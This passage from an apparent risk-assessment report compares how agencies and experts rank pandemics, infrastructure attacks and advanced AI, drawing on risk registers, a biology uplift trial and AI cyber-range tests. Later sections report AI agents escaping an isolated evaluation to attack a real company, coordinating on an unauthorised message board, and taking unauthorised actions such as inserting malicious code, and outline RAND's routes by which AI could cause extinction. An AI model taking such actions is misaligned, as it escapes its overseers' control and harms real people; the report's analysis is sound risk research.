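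In *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the UK government, describes the register as a planning tool for professionals, not a prediction. A hospital with enough staff and oxygen for the worst plausible pandemic can probably manage a milder one. But this only works if the scenario resembles what happens. Before 2023, the UK based its pandemic planning on an influenza scenario. In 2024, the public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government has since begun to consider several varied scenarios when it assesses impact.

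### The 2026 ratings

The table gives the ratings for the risks closest to the three threats. Most come from the matrix and text of the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The rating for a cyberattack on water comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

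| Scenario | Impact | Likelihood | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5, catastrophic | 5–25% | Five years |
| Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water | 5, catastrophic | 5–25% | Five years |
| National power outage | 5, catastrophic | Below 5% | Five years |
| CBRN attack, most severe entry | 5, catastrophic | Below 5% | Two years |
| Outbreak of an emerging infectious disease | 4, significant | 5–25% | Five years |
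| Conventional attack on infrastructure | 4, significant | 1–5% | Two years |
| Cyberattack, general entry | 3, moderate | 5–25% | Two years |
| Cyberattack on water infrastructure | 3, moderate | 5–25% | Two years |
| Advanced AI | No entry | No entry | |

A water failure and a pandemic rank joint highest in the table. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), published by a professional body for people who keep organisations running through emergencies, names them as the most severe risks now facing the UK. Water failure reached the top impact level only in this edition. The government raised its score because further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected, not because pipes and pumps had become less safe.

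The register, like other risk matrices, doesn't distinguish between disasters within its highest impact band, so a pandemic and a water failure can both get the top score without being equally bad. The 2023 register put the toll of its worst-case pandemic at up to 840,000 deaths in the UK, a little over 1% of the population. A water failure would be very unlikely to kill nearly that many people.

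The ratings for infrastructure also depend on the cause. The water and power scenarios rated catastrophic in impact, level with a pandemic, are in the register's section on accidents and system failures. The government gives deliberate attacks on infrastructure lower impact scores, though it considers some of them fairly likely.

Officials may still think some attacks could be catastrophic. In the 2025 edition, the published score for conventional attacks on infrastructure was an average of several scenarios, which could hide a severe one among milder ones. The government also leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public version. And a successful attack could cause the same nationwide blackout as an accident, and hospitals would need generators in both cases.

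Biological attacks are harder to identify because the guide's three entries for CBRN attacks, which range from limited to catastrophic impact, don't specify the weapon involved. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, from an older edition, may indicate what officials had in mind. It describes one scenario with a small, targeted release of a biological agent and another with a widespread release that could have catastrophic effects.

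An engineered pathogen could fall under several entries in the UK's lists. It would count as a pandemic if it spread around the world, but might count as an outbreak of an emerging disease if health services contained it early. A terrorist release would be a CBRN attack, and the 2025 register also had an entry for the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory. The World Economic Forum's list divides biology in a similar way, but the division does less harm in the UK register because the register exists mainly to prepare for consequences, and a hospital needs much the same beds and protective equipment whether a virus came from a bat or a laboratory.

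The origin matters much more for prevention. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA can stop only the viruses that someone is trying to build. A government that sees only "pandemic: catastrophic, 5–25%" knows it should prepare for disease but not how much of the danger comes from engineering.

### Why AI has no place on the matrix

The register covers only acute risks, meaning separate events that call for an emergency response. The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* assesses such challenges, including the use and capability of AI and the expansion of engineering biology, a field that overlaps with synthetic biology.

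Slow dangers are hard to place on a risk matrix because they have no clear beginning. Officials can ask how likely a dam is to burst within five years, but asking how likely AI is to start affecting jobs or public debate isn't useful, because it already does. They could ask how likely the effects are to pass a certain level, but the likelihood score would depend mostly on the level they chose.

AI also amplifies other dangers on the list. The government's example is cyberattacks, which AI can automate, so that attackers work faster and need less skill. On the register, this would raise the attackers' ability and therefore the likelihood of a cyberattack. But the likelihood bands are so wide that the chance of an attack could rise from 6% to 24% without changing its score, so the danger from AI could grow considerably without any change to the matrix.

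The government tries to deal with this by making the officials in charge of each risk show how chronic risks, including AI, affect it. That is a sensible way to handle AI as an amplifier of other risks, but it works less well for loss of control, which could begin suddenly and require an emergency response within hours. Officials could write a reasonable worst-case scenario for loss of control, such as an AI system copying itself across several data centres and its operators needing a week to shut it down. The practical obstacle would be agreeing on the scenario's likelihood.

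Existing forecasts show how hard that would be. The Forecasting Research Institute panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% under slow progress, which would score 1 on the register's scale, and at 1% under rapid progress, which would score 2 or 3. The Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities would score 4, the same as a pandemic. The comparison is rough, because the definitions of catastrophe differ and the register covers harm to one country. But it suggests that AI could appear almost anywhere along the top row, depending on whom officials asked and which outcomes they counted.

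The same exercise gives the worst engineered pathogens the lowest likelihood score. The 2022 tournament's biology experts put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, which comes to just under 0.2% in five years if spread evenly over the period. Officials might not score such an event at all, because they discount highly unlikely variations before they write the scenario.

IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks and Major Crises* reports that a House of Lords committee found many UK plans deal with one emergency at a time, such as a power failure or a cyberattack, and not with several that develop together. The committee also warned that AI could make cyber threats larger and more complex. The government already tells companies to check whether their plans would work if power and water failed at once. But when risks are listed separately, it is easy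 to miss a danger whose main effect is to cause several of them.

### The US assessment of global catastrophes

The United States has tried a method closer to the concerns of existential-risk researchers. In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. The act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess events that could seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Congress asked for experts' estimates of the risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences where credible ones were possible. It also asked for a list that included very unlikely threats, which the UK's method tends to remove.

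The law named severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and, as a group, threats from emerging technologies. RAND's 2024 assessment for the two agencies follows this list, with AI representing emerging technologies, so its selection of six threats is not RAND's own finding about which dangers matter most.

The quality of the evidence varies widely among the six. Geologists can estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt from the deposits they leave, and astronomers can count the large asteroids that cross Earth's path. The historical record of natural pandemics is long but patchy. AI has no comparable record, and RAND did not give a probability for an AI catastrophe. It treated the pace of technical progress, and how people will use and govern the technology, as deeply uncertain, and a single figure would have hidden that uncertainty.

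RAND instead described how AI could do damage, from making existing dangers worse to leaving humans without control over their own affairs. It treated a blackout as one way an AI disaster might unfold, whereas the UK's register treats a blackout as an emergency in its own right, to which AI might contribute.

RAND judged overall that the risk of global catastrophe had been rising in recent years and would probably keep rising over the coming decade. The increase comes from human activity, since the danger from natural hazards such as supervolcanoes barely changes in ten years. RAND emphasised the speed of technological change and the weakness of international cooperation. This gives some support to people who rank AI and engineered pathogens above natural hazards, but it doesn't show which of those two should rank higher.

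### RAND's study of extinction by AI

RAND has also studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025, and Vermeer later described the study in Scientific American. They started from the hypothesis that no scenario exists in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample. They examined what an AI system would physically have to do to kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate.

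The researchers doubted that an AI system could wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, even if it could set off every warhead in the world. People live in too many places for the explosions to kill them all. The researchers also thought the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid impact that probably killed the dinosaurs, and that there were too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Changing the climate looked more feasible in principle, because some industrial gases trap heat thousands of times more strongly than carbon dioxide, but an AI system would need to make and release enormous quantities of them without anyone stopping it.

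The researchers considered pathogens a plausible but difficult route to extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, about 160 times the 5,000-person threshold that the 2022 tournament used for extinction. The researchers thought that several pathogens used together might come close to killing everyone they infected, and that an AI system might be able to spread them quickly around the world. But some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI system would have to find those people and infect them or kill them some other way.

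This finding helps explain why the superforecasters thought an engineered pathogen far more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to kill everyone. The disease itself would cause most of the deaths in the smaller catastrophe, but killing everyone would require deliberately pursuing the survivors, which a virus can't do. An AI system that controlled machines or persuaded people to help might be able to, so on this reasoning a pathogen is most dangerous to the whole species when something else directs the attack.

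Vermeer and his colleagues thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for AI to cause human extinction. An AI system would have to aim to cause extinction, control key physical systems, get human help or hide its actions for long enough, and keep running after the people who maintain it were gone.

This method covers only means of extinction that human researchers can already describe. An AI system much more capable than its designers might find another, just as a medieval general could not have listed nuclear weapons among the ways to destroy a city. The study therefore doesn't prove that AI is safe. But the same limitation would apply to any study that failed to find a route to extinction, so it can't by itself show that the danger is large. The study is more useful for identifying what to watch, such as whether AI systems are gaining control of chemical plants or laboratories.

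The result is also limited to human extinction. The researchers would not count a pandemic that killed seven billion people as a success for the AI system, or a permanent AI takeover that left most people alive. Someone can accept their whole argument and still think AI is the most dangerous of the three threats.

### Threat assessments by US agencies

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates US intelligence agencies, publishes an Annual Threat Assessment that describes dangers in words rather than rating them on a scale. In its introduction to the 2026 edition, ODNI (2026) names AI and quantum computing as emerging technologies that it expects to have a significant impact on national security. It also points to growing competition over supply chains and technological leadership. ODNI thus treats AI mainly as something that countries compete over and use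 against one another.

The order of topics in the annual threat assessment is a poor guide to how dangerous the agencies think each one is. Director Tulsi Gabbard said in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) that the assessment followed the priorities of the National Security Strategy, with threats to the homeland first and global risks afterwards. Her first detailed example was illegal immigration. The 2024 assessment opened with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, while the 2025 one, the first under the new administration, opened with drug cartels and terrorists. The relative danger of these threats is unlikely to have changed that much within a year.

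The 2025 edition also shows how the three threats can be split up among other categories. It was organised mainly by actor, so it covered attacks on infrastructure as something particular countries might do. A prominent example was China's effort to gain hidden access to US infrastructure networks that it could use in a conflict. Biological weapons appeared as possible state programmes, and AI largely as a field in which China wanted to lead. Intelligence agencies are good at finding out what other governments intend, but this structure has no obvious place for dangers with no foreign government behind them, such as a natural virus or a dangerous mistake by an American AI company.

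The Department of Homeland Security organizes its Homeland Threat Assessment around its duties. The 2025 edition, published in October 2024, has sections on public safety, borders and immigration, critical infrastructure, and economic security. Infrastructure has its own section because protecting it is one of the department's main jobs, while biological weapons and AI are covered in the other sections. A page count would put infrastructure well ahead of both, mostly because of how the department divides its work.

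### Why these agencies put infrastructure higher

Part of the reason is how far ahead they look. Looking further ahead raises all small, constant risks by nearly the same proportion, so it changes the ranking mainly when people expect one danger to grow. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about 213 times their estimate for 2030, whereas a constant risk would have grown only about tenfold. An agency that looks two to five years ahead leaves out nearly all of the period in which these forecasters expected AI to become dangerous.

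Agencies that handle emergencies also have to restore lost services. The UK government can bring water in tankers, hand out bottles and, if an outage lasts for weeks, consider moving people to places that still have a supply. Its officials need to know in advance how many people each measure might have to reach. Water and power are a natural focus for their plans because storms, accidents and attacks can all cut them off. According to the UK government, every local risk register in England treats water interruptions, power outages and pandemics as high priorities, along with floods, severe weather and terrorism.

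Nobody would be left to recover from extinction, so a government can only try to prevent it. That work falls to people who negotiate treaties, regulate laboratories or test AI models, not to emergency services. Existential-risk researchers give irreversibility great weight, but it is not one of the seven kinds of harm on the UK scale. A broken power grid and a permanent loss of human control can both score 5, and the register has no way to show that engineers could repair only the grid.

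Governments and existential-risk researchers sometimes use the same words for different things. In the foreword to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a report on the previous year's progress, ministers write that biological risks regularly top the national register and pose "an existential threat to our way of life", referring to what the Covid-19 pandemic showed. Few existential-risk researchers would call that pandemic an existential threat, because it was a terrible national emergency but never put humanity in danger of extinction.

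Nobody can reasonably blame a water regulator for not planning for human extinction. But if every agency leaves out dangers that are slow, unprecedented or outside its duties, a government can have a careful plan for every entry on its risk register and still have nobody responsible for an AI system that escapes control.

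## What tests and real incidents show

The judgements in official registers and expert surveys rest on very uneven evidence. There are records of real attacks on power and water supplies, but the direct evidence on engineered pathogens and advanced AI comes mostly from tests. A test can cover things that nobody has done yet, but its designers usually have to leave out much of what would make those things difficult in practice.

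### Biological attacks so far

Apart from Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War, the known biological attacks of the past century were mostly small. In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee religious movement contaminated restaurant food in Oregon with salmonella and made 751 people ill, but nobody died. In 1993 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and some trained scientists, released anthrax in Tokyo without causing any known illness. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist who worked on anthrax at an army laboratory, though he died before any trial.

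Neither disease spreads easily from person to person, so none of these attacks could have started a pandemic. The cases also suggest that money and intent do not make up for a lack of skill, although three cases are too few to prove it. Much of the concern about AI and biology is that a chatbot could supply the missing skill. Researchers call this added ability uplift, the difference between what a person can do with a tool and without it.

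### The laboratory trial

The best direct evidence on uplift comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

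Between June and August 2025, the participants worked alone and without a teacher in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial is used in gene therapy and is not known to cause disease. The researchers who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

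Success meant completing the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

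Hong and colleagues planned their trial expecting success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the headline figures don't show that AI made no difference.

Some other results point towards a small benefit. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also divided four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps a larger share of the AI group completed the step. They combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

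The researchers chose this statistical model after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. Its range of estimates includes no benefit. The upper end is probably more useful, since it means the AI models would be unlikely to more than about triple the success of novices like these.

A success rate of 5% doesn't mean that one novice in twenty could make a biological weapon. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let people attempt each task separately. A real attacker would have to obtain everything without attracting attention, combine the steps, and handle something far more dangerous. But an attacker could also take longer than eight weeks, and might already have scientific training.

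The models tested are also out of date. Hong and colleagues warn that newer systems make fewer errors in biology and that their results may not represent the worst case. No comparable public trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared, so the only large experiment on this question used the AI available in the summer of 2025.

### Why written tests and laboratory results differ

AI models had done much better on a written test. For the Virology Capabilities Test, virologists wrote difficult questions about what to do when a laboratory procedure goes wrong. When Götting and colleagues introduced the test in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44% of the questions correctly, while virologists scored about 22% on questions matched to their own specialities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives a similar expert score, 21.1%, for a text-only version that omits the 172 questions,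 out of 279, that require images. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so a high score indicates practical knowledge of virology, not of weapons in particular.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that current systems are up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

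But the virologists' low scores are a reason to be cautious about this result. People who get only a fifth of the questions right still run virology laboratories, so the test must leave out much of what the work requires. A scientist in the lab can look at the cells, ask a colleague or try again.

Virologists wrote the questions and stated the problem in the right technical terms. Without that expertise, a novice might not notice that anything has gone wrong, know which details to give the AI model, or recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues give this as one possible explanation for their results. The models could explain how to grow cells, but they often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a hand movement by watching someone do it.

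Over the trial, people in the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Within the AI group, heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter users, so the problem does not seem to be that people used the models too little. They may have lacked the skill to ask good questions, since they had only four hours of training with AI before the trial.

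Laboratory work also takes many steps, and one failure can ruin the rest. Someone with an 80% chance of getting each of ten steps right, and no second attempts, would finish about 11% of the time. At 90% per step, the figure rises to 35%. Even slight help from a model at every step could therefore make a large difference to a long project, though help with nine steps might make none if the model failed badly at the tenth.

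### What developers have concluded about their own models

AI companies can't wait for an eight-week trial before each model release, so they rely on written tests, experts' opinions and smaller experiments. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company distinguishes between help with known chemical and biological weapons and help with novel ones. It judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons.

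The difference between known and novel pathogens affects how biology ranks at different sizes of disaster. If AI helps more people make a known pathogen, attacks become more likely, but the worst possible attack may stay much the same. Health agencies may also have vaccines or treatments for a known disease. A novel pathogen could be worse than anything doctors have seen, so it matters more to people who worry about extinction. But a known pathogen could still kill millions of people, so Anthropic's judgement about novel weapons is reassuring about only part of the danger.

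OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" risk in biology since July 2025. It gave the first model this rating as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A "High" rating can therefore mean that a company can't rule out a danger, rather than that it has demonstrated one. The companies are also judging their own products, and outsiders usually can't repeat the tests.

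The public versions of these models have safeguards, but AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. For two models released six months apart, though, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as the other's for some kinds of malicious request. Better safeguards could keep the practical risk from growing as fast as the models' knowledge, at least for models that users can't download and alter.

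### Attacks on power and water

Attacks on infrastructure have a much longer record. The table lists some of the better-documented ones, including two that did not involve computers. The figures for Braham come from NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026), and those for the British power plant come from Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026).

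| Attack | Effect | Duration | Deaths reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, December 2015, hackers | About 225,000 customers without power | One to six hours | None |
| Kyiv, December 2016, hackers | Part of the city without power | About an hour | None |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022, gunfire | About 45,000 customers without power | Up to four days | One |
| Erris, Ireland, December 2023, hackers | About 180 homes without water | Two days | None |
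| Lviv, Ukraine, January 2024, hackers | More than 600 apartment buildings without heating | About two days | None |
| Berlin, September 2025, arson | About 50,000 households and businesses without power | Up to 60 hours | None |
| Braham, Minnesota, July 2026, hackers | City of 1,700 asked to save water | A few hours | None |
| Gas-turbine plant, UK, 2026, hackers | Plant offline | Four days | None |

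The attacks in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 caused the first known blackouts from hacking. But gunfire and arson have done at least as much damage, and the gunfire in North Carolina is the only attack in the table with a reported death. An 87-year-old woman died after her oxygen machine lost power, and the state medical examiner ruled her death a homicide. People who depend on medical equipment at home are likely to be among the first to die in any long outage.

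War has caused much larger failures. Russia has bombed Ukraine's power system repeatedly since October 2022, and that November President Volodymyr Zelensky said that more than ten million people were without electricity. Deaths from lost power are hard to separate from the war's other deaths. Still, repair crews and help from neighbouring countries kept the system going through years of attacks far larger than any by hackers. This is some evidence against the most extreme predictions about a national blackout, although Ukraine never lost all its power for months.

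### The 2026 attacks on American water systems

In late July 2026, hackers attacked water systems across the United States. They targeted more than 30 in Minnesota in two days, Stengle and Tucker (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Systems Being Investigated*. In Braham, they shut down the controls for the well and the treatment plant, so the city had only the water in its tower. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the supply in a couple of hours. In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, crews kept the water running throughout.

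Other states had similar trouble. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*, nine systems in Michigan were attacked, with no effect on public health. Clayton County, outside Atlanta, briefly told residents to boil their water after a pump station failed. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told NPR that he could not remember the operations of so many targets being affected at once.

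The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (July 30, 2026) reported flooding and loss of water pressure. When pressure falls, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so an attack on a pump could make people ill even if the attackers never touch the water treatment. Some utilities also had to operate by hand for a sustained period, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*.

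The FBI initially knew of incidents in at least seven states, and SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* mentions later reports of attacks in 12. In August the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July.

SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) presents the figure in its title as a count of utilities, although one utility could own several exposed systems. The country has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, so the attackers reached only a small fraction of them. The targeted utilities also didn't necessarily lose service. Minnesota counted a water system as affected once investigators confirmed malicious activity involving its technology, even if it kept supplying water.

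Investigators had not officially named a culprit by mid-August. Several experts suspected Iran, and Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) notes that two groups with Iranian links claimed responsibility for the Minnesota attack. One of them, CyberAv3ngers, had also claimed attacks on American water utilities in 2023. Such claims are weak evidence because these groups want publicity and can take credit for attacks they did not carry out.

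The attackers had many weak targets. In May 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 broke legal requirements for protection against physical and computer attacks, according to techyes' *Cyberattack drinking water epa inspection enforcement alert*. Some had not taken basic steps such as changing default passwords or removing former employees' access. The agency may have inspected the systems it was already worried about, so the 70% might not hold nationwide. But small utilities often lack the money and staff to fix such problems, and two years later CISA was still telling water companies to replace default passwords and disconnect exposed equipment from the internet.

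### Whether attackers have used AI against infrastructure

In the clearest case, Dragos reported in May 2026 that an attacker had used commercial AI models, mainly Anthropic's Claude, while breaking into several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water utility's management system as a possible way to reach the utility's industrial equipment, but Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached it. The AI saved the attacker time and reduced the expertise the attacker needed, but it did not invent any new method of attack.

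Help Net Security adds that, as of October 2026, nobody had publicly attributed the recent physical disruptions to AI, including those at American water utilities and the British power plant. Investigators might not be able to tell whether AI was used, since an attack planned with a chatbot can leave the same traces as one planned without it. Still, security was so poor in the known successful attacks on water systems that the hackers would hardly have needed AI.

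Tests suggest that AI could help attack harder targets. Booz Allen, an American defence and technology contractor, built a replica of a factory's control system with hundreds of devices and set AI models eight goals for attacking it. The models achieved all eight, and in the final test they took control of a robotic arm and moved it. In one run, a model went from breaking through the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models needed a person's approval before causing any physical movement.

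Firewalls and other defences slowed the models down, but the models often found a way around them. They mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done, in a fraction of the time. This affects the likelihood of harm more than the severity of the worst case, because one group could attempt many attacks at once.

The security company Frenos tested how well AI models could plan attacks, rather than carry them out. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the three best commercial models produced workable plans against simulated water and power systems between 89.5% and 92.9% of the time. Among models that anyone can download, the best American one did so 5.2% of the time and the best foreign one 36.2%. Frenos gave the models the information they needed, and some of the plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker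 did not have. Both companies sell security services, so they have a commercial reason to publicise the danger. Their results deserve more weight where they agree with those of AISI, which does not sell such services.

### What frequent small attacks say about large ones

The record shows that attacks on infrastructure are common and that most do limited harm, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a very large one will occur. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 attacks a year each cut off at least 1,000 people. If attacks ten times as large are ten times as rare, one that cuts off at least a million people will happen about once in ten years. If they are a hundred times as rare, it will happen about once in 10,000 years. A few years of records could show which pattern holds for attacks on towns, but not whether it continues up to attacks on whole countries.

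To cause a very large disaster, attackers would also have to hit many places at once, keep them out of action after stored water and fuel ran out, and stop staff from operating the equipment by hand. The Minnesota attack did the first on a modest scale, probably because the utilities used similar equipment. It did neither of the others, and the manual controls worked. This is good evidence that ordinary precautions limit the damage from such attacks, provided utilities keep enough staff who can work without computers.

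Past attacks might make the danger look smaller than it is if the most capable attackers are holding back. For example, a count of blackouts leaves out any hidden access that China already has to American infrastructure. But the same argument can justify almost any fear, since a lack of attacks could then be taken as evidence of hidden preparation. Planners can avoid some of this problem by testing how long a city could manage without power or water, which does not require guessing what attackers intend.

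### The UK's simulated network attacks

AISI tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network and requires 32 steps. Another, "Cooling Tower", imitates a seven-step attack on industrial control equipment, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

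In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete the industrial test, Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. It was the first model to finish both tests.

Both ranges are much easier than a real attack. They represent small networks with no active defence, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI also gave models large amounts of computing power and found that performance would probably still improve with more. A 30% success rate on an undefended simulation does not mean that the model could black out a city in 30% of attempts, but an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a high success rate.

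AISI also tracks the length of the computer security tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than the trend predicted. AISI cautions that only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, so it can't tell at what length the newest models would begin to fail.

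The most recent test is harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a range with stronger security and no planted route to success. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that an equipment fault did not interrupt. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the test took five months to build and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help.

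Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates the office network of a commercial research company, not a power station, so it provides no direct evidence about attacks on industrial equipment. But attackers often go through a company's office network to reach its industrial controls, so a model that could break into both would be more dangerous than one that could break into only one.

The result may overstate the practical danger. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and had nobody defending the network. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers had intended, although the models still had no passwords. An outside attacker would first have to gain that access, then either escape the notice of any security team or finish before it could respond.

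AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The models had no internet access during the test, and they formed and tested their own ideas in a way the testers had not seen before. The results may therefore understate what the models can do while still overstating how often an attack would succeed against a well-defended company. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

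Cost may soon limit attackers less. A successful run cost a median of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 with GPT-6 Astra. At that price, an attacker who had the model without its safeguards could afford to try hundreds of targets. The Jakarta Post lists recent AI-assisted attacks against the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

### The "Critical" rating and the agents that left their tests

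OpenAI had already reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra. On September 1, 2026, it named Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. The rating describes what the model could do without restrictions, not how likely a disaster is. OpenAI limited access to the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The later AISI results independently support the company's view that the model's abilities are unusual.

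All these tests measure whether a model can carry out an attack when someone tells it to. Loss of control is a different danger, and the evidence on it comes mainly from tests that went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities of AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

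On July 20, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers. The attack fits part of the definition of loss of control, since the agents acted against their operators' intentions and nobody stopped them at the time. But OpenAI could contain them once it knew what had happened, and nobody was killed. The incident is good evidence that AI systems can take serious unauthorised actions while pursuing a narrow goal, but much weaker evidence that they would try to take power or resist a determined effort to shut them down.

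In 10 of 122 AISI test runs between July 25 and 28, AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project.

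The agents in these runs had open internet access and unusually permissive instructions, so 8% is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. But the runs do show how a mistake by testers can turn an exercise into a real attack.

The table separates what has happened, what researchers have tested and what people have so far only inferred.

| Threat | Observed | Tested | Only inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
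| Engineered pathogens | Attacks with natural disease agents, most of them small; no confirmed pandemic from an engineered pathogen | AI models outscored virologists on written questions; mid-2025 models gave novices at most a modest benefit in a laboratory | A small group making and releasing a pathogen that causes a pandemic; how much 2026 models would help |
| Attacks on water and power | Outages of hours or days, with few deaths; much larger failures in wartime; an attacker using AI to find a water target in Mexico | AI models took over a replica factory and completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment | Failures across many regions for weeks or months, with mass deaths |
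| Advanced AI | Agents broke into a real company and took other unauthorised actions, without mass casualties | AI models took over simulated company networks that had no human defenders | An AI system resisting a determined effort to stop it, or killing people on a catastrophic scale |

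## What the public fears and where experts differ

Most people have never read a risk register or the results of a laboratory trial, but as voters they influence which dangers their governments try to prevent. Pollsters ask them three kinds of question: whether a particular danger is a threat, which danger on a list is the greatest, and what matters most to them. Someone could call an attack on the power grid a serious threat, name nuclear war as the greatest one and vote according to the price of food without contradiction.

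### Rating one danger at a time

When people rate each danger separately, many worry about nearly all of them. The table gives the share of Americans who were afraid or very afraid of each of seven things, out of the dozens covered by Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears* (2025).

| Fear | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberterrorism | 58.3% | 55.9% |
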